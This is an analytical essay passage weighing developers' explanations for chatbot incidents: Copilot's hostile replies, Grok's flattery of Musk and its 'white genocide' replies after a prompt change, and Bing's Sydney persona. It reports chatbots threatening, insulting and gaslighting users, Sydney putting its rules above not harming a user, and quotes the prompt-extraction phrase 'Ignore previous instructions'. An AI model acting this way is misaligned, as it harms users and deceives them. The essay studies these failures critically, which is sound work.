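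That reply supports a weaker claim than the one Microsoft made. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and turns hostile in one ordinary conversation in a million. That would be ten hostile conversations a day with ordinary users. Suppose also that 200 people copy a contrived prompt that works a quarter of the time, adding another 50. The developer could truthfully say that five-sixths of that day's hostile conversations came from the contrived prompt, but not that ordinary users don't have them.

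"A small number of prompts" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that few different wordings produced hostile replies, or that few people received them. One wording posted on Reddit can reach thousands of people. Microsoft did not publish the figures needed to separate contrived from ordinary use, which are the number of hostile replies in its logs, the share of all conversations that contained them, and the number of different wordings that led to them. The company would be right if nearly all the hostile replies came from copies of two or three prompts and began after those prompts appeared online, but wrong if they came from unrelated people asking unrelated questions.

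Microsoft also didn't say which uses it meant by "as intended", so it could treat any conversation that ended badly as unintended use. Popper's objection to protecting a theory by changing its definitions applies here. The company's claim would have been testable if it had said, for instance, that nobody would receive a threat after asking for a change of style.

Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters to help Copilot "detect and block these types of prompts". This may well have stopped the incidents, but it only blocks prompts that triggered the responses, without changing whatever made Copilot respond that way.

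The evidence supports Microsoft's account of the SupremacyAGI replies, but only partly supports its account of the emoji conversations. Users in those conversations were testing Copilot, but their request should have been harmless. Outsiders cannot test Microsoft's assurance about other users.

### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025 Grok began to rank Elon Musk above almost anyone users named. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. It also wrote that it would have picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft, and that he would make "a better communist than Joseph Stalin". On 20 November Musk wrote in a post, reproduced by MobileSyrup (2025), that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

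"Adversarial prompting" normally means wording a request to get an answer the system would not otherwise give. Some of the questions were not worded that way. One user asked "who is the single greatest person in modern history", and Grok named Musk, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The question doesn't mention Musk or hint at a preferred answer. A comparison between Musk and James does mention Musk, but Grok could still have chosen James, the professional athlete.

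Grok also kept praising Musk when users pushed for a less flattering answer. When people objected to its answers about his fitness, it credited him with training in judo, karate, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and "no-rules street fighting", MobileSyrup reported.

Musk's account fits some of the material. eWeek's *Grok Thinks Elon Musk Beats LeBron James, Mike Tyson, Even Tom Cruise* (2025) describes how users who had noticed that Musk kept winning began to bait Grok with increasingly absurd questions. Grok gave its crudest answers, about bodily functions, after users had pressed it, and a ridiculous question may invite a ridiculous reply. But because the baiting began after users had noticed the pattern, it can explain why the answers became so extreme but not how the pattern started.

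The reported timing also fits poorly with Musk's explanation. He said the manipulation happened "earlier today", a Thursday. Engadget reported that the praise had begun in the previous couple of days, and Moore, writing for the British broadcaster LBC, reported that users had begun to notice the pattern over the past week. Neither report gives a precise start date, but both suggest that the praise went on for more than a day.

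### A new model and new instructions

xAI made two changes shortly before the praise drew attention. It released a new model, Grok 4.1, on 17 November, according to the encyclopedia article *Grok (chatbot)*. It also revised the system prompts it publishes online. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* dated that revision to three days before its own report, at about the same time as the release. The effects of the new model and the new instructions therefore can't be distinguished by timing, though both changes fit the start of the episode better than a single day of hostile prompting does.

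The revised instructions contain no order to praise Musk. xAI had added a ban on "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its answers on "any beliefs stated in past Grok posts or by Elon Musk or xAI". The Verge found nothing in the instructions that clearly explained the behaviour. If anything, the new text should have made Grok less deferential. Chatbots sometimes respond badly to being told not to do something, as Copilot did with emojis, so the mention of Musk could conceivably have backfired. That is a guess, but xAI could test it by removing the line and asking the same questions again.

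The Verge's reporter also put the comparison with James to Grok's private chatbot, outside X. It replied that James had "a significantly better physique". If the wording of the question had manipulated Grok on X, it might have had the same effect in the private chatbot. This was one question asked once, but the difference suggests that something specific to the X version mattered, such as its instructions, the posts it retrieved or the version of the model behind it.

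xAI had already acknowledged a related tendency four months earlier. In July 2025 it found that Grok 4, when someone asked for its opinion, would infer that it ought to agree with Musk or the company and would search X for his views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt in response. A note in the new prompt called the behaviour unwanted and promised a fix to the underlying model. Deferring to a man's opinions is not quite the same as calling him a better athlete than LeBron James. But xAI knew that Grok gave Musk special weight in reply to ordinary questions, and had itself traced this to the model. Musk had also complained that July that Grok was too eager to please users, a weakness in the chatbot even when a user exploits it.

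Engadget asked xAI several questions, including why it had deleted many of the posts, and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". Because of the deletions, outsiders can no longer collect all of Grok's answers about Musk and count how many followed neutral questions. Moore reported that by Friday Grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people.

The evidence contradicts Musk's explanation of the overall pattern, because Grok praised him in reply to plain questions and kept doing so when users objected. A fair test of the rest of his explanation would be to ask Grok to make the same comparisons with other famous businessmen in Musk's place. If Grok said that they would also beat Mike Tyson, the fault was a general tendency to go along with users' prompts. If it said this only about Musk, users are very unlikely to have caused the preference.

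### When the hostile user is the expected user

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The difference between an unusual request and ordinary use of a feature matters even more here, because an image tool exists to produce the picture the user describes. If it produces a sexualised picture of a real person on a plainly worded first request, the user has not manipulated it. The tool has worked as built, and the question is why its developer allowed the request. After adversarial prompting, the logs would instead contain refusals, followed by a success once the user had disguised or reworded the request.

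As with Copilot, the number of sexualised images is useful evidence. A few could be the work of a few persistent people, but very large numbers, made by many accounts with simple requests, would mean that anyone who wanted to use the feature that way could. An outside estimate would need a random sample of all the images the tool produced, because a collection of complaints would overstate the share that were sexualised. It would also need a stated rule for what counts as sexualised, and the requests themselves, because an image alone doesn't show how hard the user had to work to get it.

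A developer may also say that users are legally responsible for what they make. That can be correct, but it doesn't explain why the tool complied with their requests.

Blaming hostile users is also a weaker defence here than it was for Copilot. Someone who goads a chatbot into insulting him is the main person to read the insult, so a developer can reasonably say that he got what he asked for. But the person in a sexualised image typically had no part in the request. A developer that blames the users who made such images is also blaming the people its safeguard was supposed to stop.

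## Long conversations: Microsoft's account of Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft began a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, searched the web and cited the pages it used. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, or claimed to have feelings. This time Microsoft attributed the trouble to long conversations rather than an attack, and so gave up the assumption that people would ask a search engine only a few questions.

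In some of these conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney. Users had learned the name by typing commands such as "Ignore previous instructions", which got Bing to print a list of its rules. The list included a rule against disclosing the name. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

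The best-known conversation lasted about two hours. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023), a New York Times columnist, described steering Bing from ordinary searches towards personal topics. It told him about fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and said it wanted to break its rules and become human. Then, "out of nowhere", it declared that it loved him. Roose found the chatbot very capable when he used it for searching, and thought Sydney was a separate persona that appeared only in extended conversation.

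### Confusion and mirroring

Microsoft published its explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, on the night of Wednesday 15 February, a few hours before Roose's column appeared, GeekWire reported. Most of the post covers other matters, such as sports scores and the fact that 71 per cent of ratings of Bing's answers were favourable. The Bing team wrote that "in long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" the chatbot could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into replies that were unhelpful or did not match "our designed tone".

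Microsoft gave two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Microsoft said that this mirroring "requires a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it". It was considering a button to restart the conversation as a remedy for the confusion, and more user control as a remedy for the mirroring.

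These causes predict different things. If confusion was responsible, trouble should grow with length even when the user is friendly, and it should look like confusion, with repeated answers or replies to a question from ten minutes earlier. Clearing the conversation should end it. But nothing about confusion explains why a muddled chatbot would become angry rather than dull. If mirroring was responsible, the user's tone matters, and length matters only because it takes time to set a tone. Bing might then be rude to a rude person on the second message and stay polite through a hundred friendly ones. (xAI would blame a form of mirroring in 2025, after finding an instruction about tone in Grok's prompt.)

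Roose's conversation partly fits both causes. It was long, and he kept asking Bing about its darker side, so its dark answers are not very surprising. Bing's declaration of love is harder to explain as mirroring, because Roose had not expressed love for Bing.

Microsoft released two figures on conversation length. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Two days after its first post, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that about 1 per cent had 50 or more. It is not clear whether "messages" includes Bing's replies. If it does, the 15 questions at which Microsoft said trouble began make about 30 messages, so between about 1 and 10 per cent of conversations reached that length.

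That is a small share of conversations, but it could involve a larger share of users. If 10 per cent of conversations are long, and long ones occur at random, a user who has ten conversations has a 65 per cent chance of having at least one long one. If only 1 per cent are long, the chance is about 10 per cent. Long conversations probably cluster among enthusiasts, which would lower both chances, and most long conversations presumably passed without incident. "Most of you won't run into it" may well have been true, but the figures on length aren't enough to establish it.

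### Hostility after a few messages

A counterexample to Microsoft's account would be a hostile reply in a short conversation with a user who was not hostile. Two of the most widely shared cases from that fortnight come close.

Willison, a programmer who collected early examples, traced one of them to a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver, who had asked for showtimes for *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The film had been in cinemas since December, but Bing replied that it would not come out for another ten months. Fast Company Middle East reported that Bing then insisted the date was February 2022 and told the user, "Please don't doubt me." When the user said their device showed 2023, Bing suggested that the device might have a virus, according to Firstpost. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) recounts that Bing later called the user "unreasonable and stubborn"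 and asked for an apology.

In Firstpost's summary, the user does only three things before the remark about the virus: makes the request, corrects Bing and appeals to the device. The full conversation was longer, but the quarrel began almost at once. Bing was certainly confused about the year, and IFLScience noted that it seemed to believe it was 2022 and 2023 at the same time. But it wasn't confused about which question it was answering, and a long conversation hadn't caused the mistake. Mirroring doesn't explain much either. Even if Bing was matching the user's insistence, the user was only correcting a false statement, and Bing responded with accusations.

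Marvin von Hagen's case is a better counterexample. Von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, was one of the people who extracted Bing's rules, and he posted them on Twitter on 9 February. Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. In Tech Newsday's account, *Bing chatbot threatens user*, he introduced himself and asked for Bing's honest opinion, and Bing replied with details of his studies, an internship at Tesla and his birthday. It then called him talented and curious, "but also a threat to my security and privacy". In the version TechRadar quotes, Bing added that "my rules are more important than not harming you".

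Bing called von Hagen a threat in its first or second reply, to a polite question, so neither confusion from a long session nor mirroring of a hostile tone can explain it. Bing's search results and its rules look more relevant. It had searched the web for von Hagen and found his post about the rules, which were confidential by their own terms. TechRadar thought a clash with the rules had probably produced the threat. Microsoft's post mentions neither the rules nor the search results as a cause of bad conversations.

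A chatbot that looks people up and threatens them over something they once posted has a fault, however they talk to it. This applies even though von Hagen could be considered a hostile user, since he had obtained the system prompt the week before.

These cases rest largely on screenshots, and The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* warned that the newspaper could not independently verify the ones it described. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce the viral conversations and found that reusing the same prompts "never seems to work". He wondered whether Bing was learning or Microsoft was updating it, though the replies could also have varied by chance. He succeeded when he followed up on von Hagen's tweet. A second person getting a similar result makes forgery less likely and suggests that the search results affected Bing's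 replies.

Thompson's failures also suggest that hostile replies were not easy to get, which supports Microsoft on that point. GeekWire's reporter had a long exchange in which Bing repeatedly made basic mistakes and denied being wrong, but he kept using it every day. He thought the stories about Bing, including his own, focused too much on unusual examples.

### Complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude chatbot named Sydney. Fortune (2023) names the user as Deepa Gupta and quotes one of Sydney's replies, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Bloomberg (2023) quotes others, in which Sydney told the user "You are either desperate or delusional" and "I am perfect and superior." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found the same arguing and gaslighting that users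 met in February 2023, along with an obsession with an imaginary battle between Sydney's creator and "Sophia".

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but their November date is a good reason to think they were. A hoaxer would have had to invent Sydney's manner more than two months before the public saw it. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

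Sydney's November replies came before the February preview, so nothing specific to the preview, such as the publicity or the journalists, can have caused them. Length could still be a cause, because Gupta's conversation may also have been long.

The thread weakens Microsoft's claim that it was surprised. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, tweeted that nobody had complained of this kind of behaviour during the year Sydney had been running in several markets. He later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some complaints (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). On the forum, a second user had written that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", and the customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what they were talking about. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology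 officer, said that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but members of the public had already discovered it when Microsoft tried the chatbot on them.

Every explanation of Sydney depends partly on which model Gupta was talking to. If an older and quite different model produced the same insults, the cause was probably something both versions shared, such as the rules or Microsoft's own conversational data. If Gupta was talking to an early copy of the model behind the new Bing, that model itself may have been the cause. In February 2023, Microsoft pointed to an older model. Its communications director, Caitlin Roulston, said that Sydney was an old codename for a feature "based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020 (MobileSyrup, 2023).

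In June 2024, Roose (2024) reported an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from a joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board. By his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

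Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. The NZ Herald's first version of the article includes his statement that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After publication he reversed himself, saying Microsoft had found that Bing "did run a small flight", meaning a trial on a fraction of users, that included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

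The admission doesn't establish that the early GPT-4 produced the replies Gupta received. The trial "mixed in" its results with those of an older model, and Microsoft has not said which model those replies came from. Shaw's second statement also leaves some of Kokotajlo's allegations unanswered, including those about what the board knew of Bing's behaviour.

OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the February launch about building a search chatbot on the unreleased model. These accounts rely largely on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI's staff have an interest in blaming Microsoft.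 But together with Shaw's reversal, they make it likely that some people at both companies had reason to expect strange replies, regardless of what Parakhin's team had noticed.

### The turn limits

On Friday 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After five turns, Bing asked the user to start a new topic and cleared the conversation. Microsoft now blamed only very long sessions. "Updates to Chat" says they confused "the underlying chat model", and the company's next post, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, refers to "a handful of cases" of this. Neither post mentions mirroring as a cause.

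Users complained, and Microsoft soon began to relax the limits. The figures below come from Microsoft's posts and from announcements by Parakhin and another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, reported in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* and Digital Trends (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
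|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |

If trouble had begun at 15 questions, a limit of 14 would have been enough. Microsoft set the limit at five, and a month after launch still allowed only ten. It may simply have been cautious because it was getting bad press every day, or its logs may have shown trouble starting earlier than it had told the public. Either way, the limits could not show whether 15 was the right figure, because they all kept conversations well below it.

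A limit can suppress hostile replies whatever their cause. Longer conversations contain more replies, and so more chances for a bad one. Suppose, with an invented figure, that every reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, no matter where in the conversation it comes. The chance that a conversation of n turns contains at least one hostile reply is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If every reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of meeting at least one hostile reply is about 0.5 per cent in a 5-turn conversation, 1.5 per cent in 15 turns and 4.9 per cent in 50. Engineers who sorted their logs by length would find hostility nearly ten times as common in the 50-turn conversations as in the 5-turn ones. They might well conclude that length had caused it, even though length doesn't make any reply more likely to be hostile in this example. A person who splits the same 50 turns into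 ten short conversations has the same 4.9 per cent chance of meeting a hostile reply.

Microsoft's account therefore requires hostile replies to become more likely as a conversation goes on. Some increase is plausible, because one bad reply can lead to worse ones, as probably happened with Copilot's emojis. Even if something other than length had made a conversation go wrong on turn three, the limit would then help by ending it before it got worse. A drop in alarming screenshots after 17 February would fit all these possibilities. It would help to compare the rate of hostile replies at turns one to five before the limit with the rates at the same turns afterwards and at later turns before it. Microsoft had the logs but didn't publish these figures.

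Microsoft was also changing other things while it raised the limits on conversation length. In late February it announced a choice of three tones, Precise, Balanced and Creative, and on 1 March Parakhin wrote that they differed in how their models were trained as well as in their prompts. Mehdi said that he was raising the limits because engineers were making "steady progress with quality of experience". According to a report carried by TechYes, it took months of work before people could have long conversations with Bing again. If long conversations became safe because Microsoft retrained the model, then the model was part of the problem, and length was at most a partial explanation.

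### An unfinished GPT-4

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed a different cause in February 2023. ChatGPT also had long conversations with people who tried to provoke it, but it very rarely threatened anybody. Branwen suggested that post-training explained the difference. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. "What if Sydney wasn't trained on OA [OpenAI] RLHF at all", he asked in a comment that Willison quoted in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. Branwen theorized that Microsoft had licensed an early GPT-4, hurriedly tuned it on sample dialogues and released it to get ahead of Google.

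If Branwen is right, hostility should appear in short conversations as well as long ones, because the fault is present from the first message. It should take a recognisable form across users who behave differently, as Sydney's wounded pride arguably did. An early copy of the same model used elsewhere should also show it, while a properly finished copy should show it rarely or never. Von Hagen's exchange and the Avatar quarrel fit the first of these predictions better than they fit Microsoft's account.

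Part of the theory was right. In February, Microsoft had described the model behind Bing only as the next generation of GPT, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. The admission about India shows that an early version was talking to the public in 2022.

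Branwen later declared his guess confirmed, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Nobody at Microsoft or OpenAI has publicly said that Microsoft released Bing without training it on human preferences. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering for responsible AI, said that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, so it had done some post-training. Microsoft staff later described a large programme in which hundreds of workers compared pairs of answers from its version of GPT-4, but it is unclear from the published account whether this happened before or after the preview. Parakhin's remark about differently trained models is also ambiguous. All of this is consistent with "too little" post-training, but also with the wrong kind, since a model tuned on chatty, emotional dialogue might learn to act sullen.

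The comparison with ChatGPT is also weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT at the time used an older and smaller model than Bing Chat, had a different system prompt and did not search the web. Any of these differences could have mattered, and von Hagen's case suggests at least the web search did.

Long conversations and poor post-training can both be part of the explanation. Long or provocative conversations trigger the behavior, and post-training shapes how the model tends to respond to them. By saying that long conversations could confuse the model, Microsoft came closer to admitting a weakness in the model itself than it had with Tay. But it described the weakness as something that arose when people used Bing in an unexpected way, rather than as a sign that the model wasn't ready. To separate the effects of conversation and post-training, someone would have to run the same conversations,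 with the same rules and search results, on the February model and the finished GPT-4, which only Microsoft and OpenAI could have done.

### Later research on long conversations

Researchers have since found that long conversations do make chatbots worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 models performed when they received all the instructions for a task at once and when a simulated user spread the same instructions over several messages. The study covered six types of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the instructions were spread out. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their better and worse attempts at the same task more than doubled. The researchers found that models guess too early, then rely on the guess and fail to recover.

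That resembles the Avatar quarrel, in which Bing gave the wrong year and then defended it. The study also gives some support to Microsoft's claim about confusion. But it measured the accuracy of answers, not their rudeness. The decline already appeared in conversations of two messages, and nothing in the study suggests a threshold near 15.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, studies personas more directly. They recorded the internal activity of three openly available models playing 275 different characters, and found a direction in that activity that tracks how close a model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant. The models stayed near that role in simulated conversations about programming, but drifted away from it when the user talked about painful emotions, as if to a therapist, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Roose had pressed Bing to reflect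 on its nature for much of his two-hour conversation. On this evidence, the subject of a conversation may matter as much as its length, which fits Roose's description of when Sydney appeared.

OpenAI made a related admission about ChatGPT in August 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could be "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published no rates, but it acknowledged that long conversations can weaken post-training it considers sound, so Microsoft's explanation was not just an excuse.

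None of this work used the model behind Bing in February 2023. Finding a mechanism in other models makes Microsoft's account more plausible, but can't show that it produced Sydney's behavior. The evidence partly supports the account. Length and persistent probing probably contributed to conversations like Roose's, but Bing threatened von Hagen without either. Outsiders can't test Microsoft's assurance that most users would never see such replies. The February model's rate of hostile replies at each turn would show how much length mattered. If the rate was about the same at the first turn as at the twentieth, long conversations were mainly where people noticed the problem.

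## Altered instructions: Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, and again in May, xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on a change to the system prompt that it said nobody had approved. It conceded that Grok's instructions were not the intended ones but kept its claim that the chatbot was "maximally truth-seeking", as Musk advertised it. Outsiders have a better chance of checking this explanation than Microsoft's remarks about long conversations, because a system prompt is a short text that they can read if they obtain it.

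### The February instruction

xAI released its Grok 3 model in the third week of February. Users soon got it to name Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and to say that Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI stopped the death penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). By 23 February users had found another line, in the instructions for Grok's searches, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the screenshots to a user who posts as Wyatt Walls.

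Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He wrote that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that the employee had come from OpenAI and not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin also said that xAI had reversed the change at once, that "Elon was not involved at any point", and that "the system is working as it should".

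The evidence that the instruction existed is strong, since users had seen the text and the company admitted to it. Its effect is less clear. *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok disclosed the instruction but still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title. After xAI removed the instruction, Jones asked again and Grok answered "Elon Musk" without hedging. That fits the explanation, but when Nolan asked Grok the question around the time of the reversal, it said that Musk amplified disinformation and was "not the top dog". A few questions asked once each are not enough to separate the instruction's effect from ordinary variation in Grok's answers.

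The text of a prompt doesn't show who changed it, when or why. Those details would be in xAI's internal records, so Babuschkin's word is the only evidence for the employee's identity and for Musk's lack of involvement. The Decoder reports that xAI's review had missed the change before a larger update went live. If so, at least one other person had a chance to stop it, and the employee was not the only one at fault. Even if Musk was not involved, the employee may have guessed what he would like. Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help.

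When Babuschkin said the system was working, he seems to have meant that users could read the prompt, object to it and get it changed. He wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," in a post that Willison reports has since been deleted (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). The prompt did include an instruction never to display it, but Babuschkin said this was to keep Grok from reciting its instructions unasked. He was right that openness had exposed the disputed line quickly, but the line had already reached the public, and nothing he announced would prevent another like it.

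### Replies about South Africa

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The phrase refers to a far-right conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are being systematically exterminated. When a baseball podcast's account asked about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a figure and then continued, "Regarding the South African context", with a paragraph on farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Grok raised the same subject when other users asked about HBO's name, cuts to Medicaid and a video of piglets. When users complained, it apologised and often returned immediately to South Africa.

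The subject was in the news because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Musk, who is from South Africa, had promoted the claim for years and did so again that week.

The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it posted a statement, quoted at length in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, saying that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies and core values. Its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*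 (2025).

### Signs of a changed prompt

Before xAI said anything, two computer scientists told 404 Media, for *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, that the system prompt was the likely cause. One of them, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta, based his argument on Grok's irrelevant replies. If xAI had carefully altered the network, he said, Grok would have brought up South Africa only in response to relevant questions. A clumsy line in the system prompt can affect answers on any subject, even baseball. He also thought that retraining would have taken much longer than this change, which he said was "clearly rolled out quickly and haphazardly".

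The irrelevance of the replies doesn't prove that the prompt was the cause, because changes inside a network can also make a model keep returning to one subject. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who also pointed to the prompt, noted that careless fine-tuning can make a model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere. He mentioned Golden Gate Claude as well, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic found the part of its model's internal activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. That version of Claude brought up the bridge when asked how to spend ten dollars.

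The form of Grok's replies, though, suggests that the cause was the prompt. Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into its answers. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest paying the bridge toll. Grok answered the question about Henderson and then discussed South Africa separately, as though the user had asked about both. A model would plausibly do that if the text placed before the question included a second topic.

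The timing also fits, but not as exactly as xAI's statement suggests. The replies started and stopped suddenly, as one would expect if somebody added a few sentences and somebody else removed them. But xAI's time of 3:15 a.m. in California is 6:15 a.m. on the East Coast, and 404 Media describes the replies as continuing "all afternoon". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* places them in the early hours. If the replies began at dawn, xAI's time is right or nearly so, but if they began around midday, something else must have happened between the change and the first replies. The timestamps on the deleted replies would show when they began.

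Outsiders tested Grok themselves while the behaviour lasted. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from the Westminster dog show and asked Grok, "is this true?" It replied that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial". In Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025), she concluded that it hardly mattered what people asked, and that somebody had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it come up too often. Gizmodo and CNBC got similar replies, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

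Golbeck's photo is good evidence that users weren't to blame, because it was clearly not an attempt to manipulate Grok into discussing South Africa. It is weaker evidence for hard-coding, since badly done fine-tuning might have produced the same reply. Posting the photo to Grok's separate app would have been a better test, because xAI said the change affected only the bot on X. If so, the app should have discussed the dog.

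### Grok's statements about its own instructions

Many people first thought to ask Grok for an explanation, but some got one without asking. According to Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025), Grok wrote in one reply, without being asked about it, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real." In another, it wrote that the instruction conflicted with its design to give truthful answers. It also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the change. As quoted in *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, that text told Grok to accept the narrative as real and to reflect that view in its responses "even if the query is unrelated".

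A chatbot reads its system prompt and can sometimes copy it out accurately, but it can also invent a plausible one, and a reader can't tell which from a single reply. Leading questions make invention more likely. Grok could also search X, where people were discussing this theory. Even an accurate copy would not show who had edited the prompt or whether they had permission, unless the prompt included that information.

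Grok's answers also contradicted each other, so anyone who accepts its confession in May needs a reason to reject its denials. eWeek reports that Grok told CNBC it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". In the February case, it first told Jones that it had never received instructions to ignore Musk's critics, then called the episode "a blip".

The text Grok gave Tufekci would fully explain why the replies were irrelevant. But Grok may have had access to those replies and made up an instruction to fit them. The text also fits poorly with the many replies that did not accept the narrative. In the one about Henderson, Grok wrote that mainstream analyses had found "no conclusive evidence of genocide". Either Grok followed the instruction to raise the subject but not the instruction to accept the claim, or the real instruction was milder than the text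 Tufekci received.

Tufekci's text would be much more credible if several people had obtained the same wording in new conversations without first showing it to Grok. xAI could also have published the wording, as Babuschkin in effect did in February when he confirmed what users had found. In May the company confirmed that the prompt had changed but not the wording of the change. Anyone with access to the same model could still put Tufekci's text into a system prompt and ask about baseball. If South Africa came up nearly every time, the text would be sufficient to cause the behaviour, though it might not be what caused it on 14 May.

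### What "unauthorized" asserts

The word "unauthorized" implies claims about the prompt, who changed it and what the company wanted, and the evidence supports some of these better than others.

Somebody almost certainly changed Grok's prompt. The suddenness, irrelevance and form of the replies all suggest this, and Grok's own statements are weak further evidence. xAI's admission is also some evidence, because its staff could check the records and the admission reflected badly on the company's controls. On this point the evidence supports xAI's explanation, although nobody outside the company has seen the altered text.

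The evidence that a single person did it is thin. In the main sentence of its statement, xAI wrote that a modification "was made" but did not say by whom. CNN reported that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", but that phrase is not in the long extract that Platformer printed. xAI did promise to ensure that its employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that an employee was responsible, but not that he or she acted alone. The company named nobody and did not say what happened to the staff involved. Fortune (2025) asked who had the authority to give Grok such an instruction and got no immediate reply. Gizmodo wrote at the time that it was "a real mystery who tinkered with Grok", and no later reporting appears to have identified anyone.

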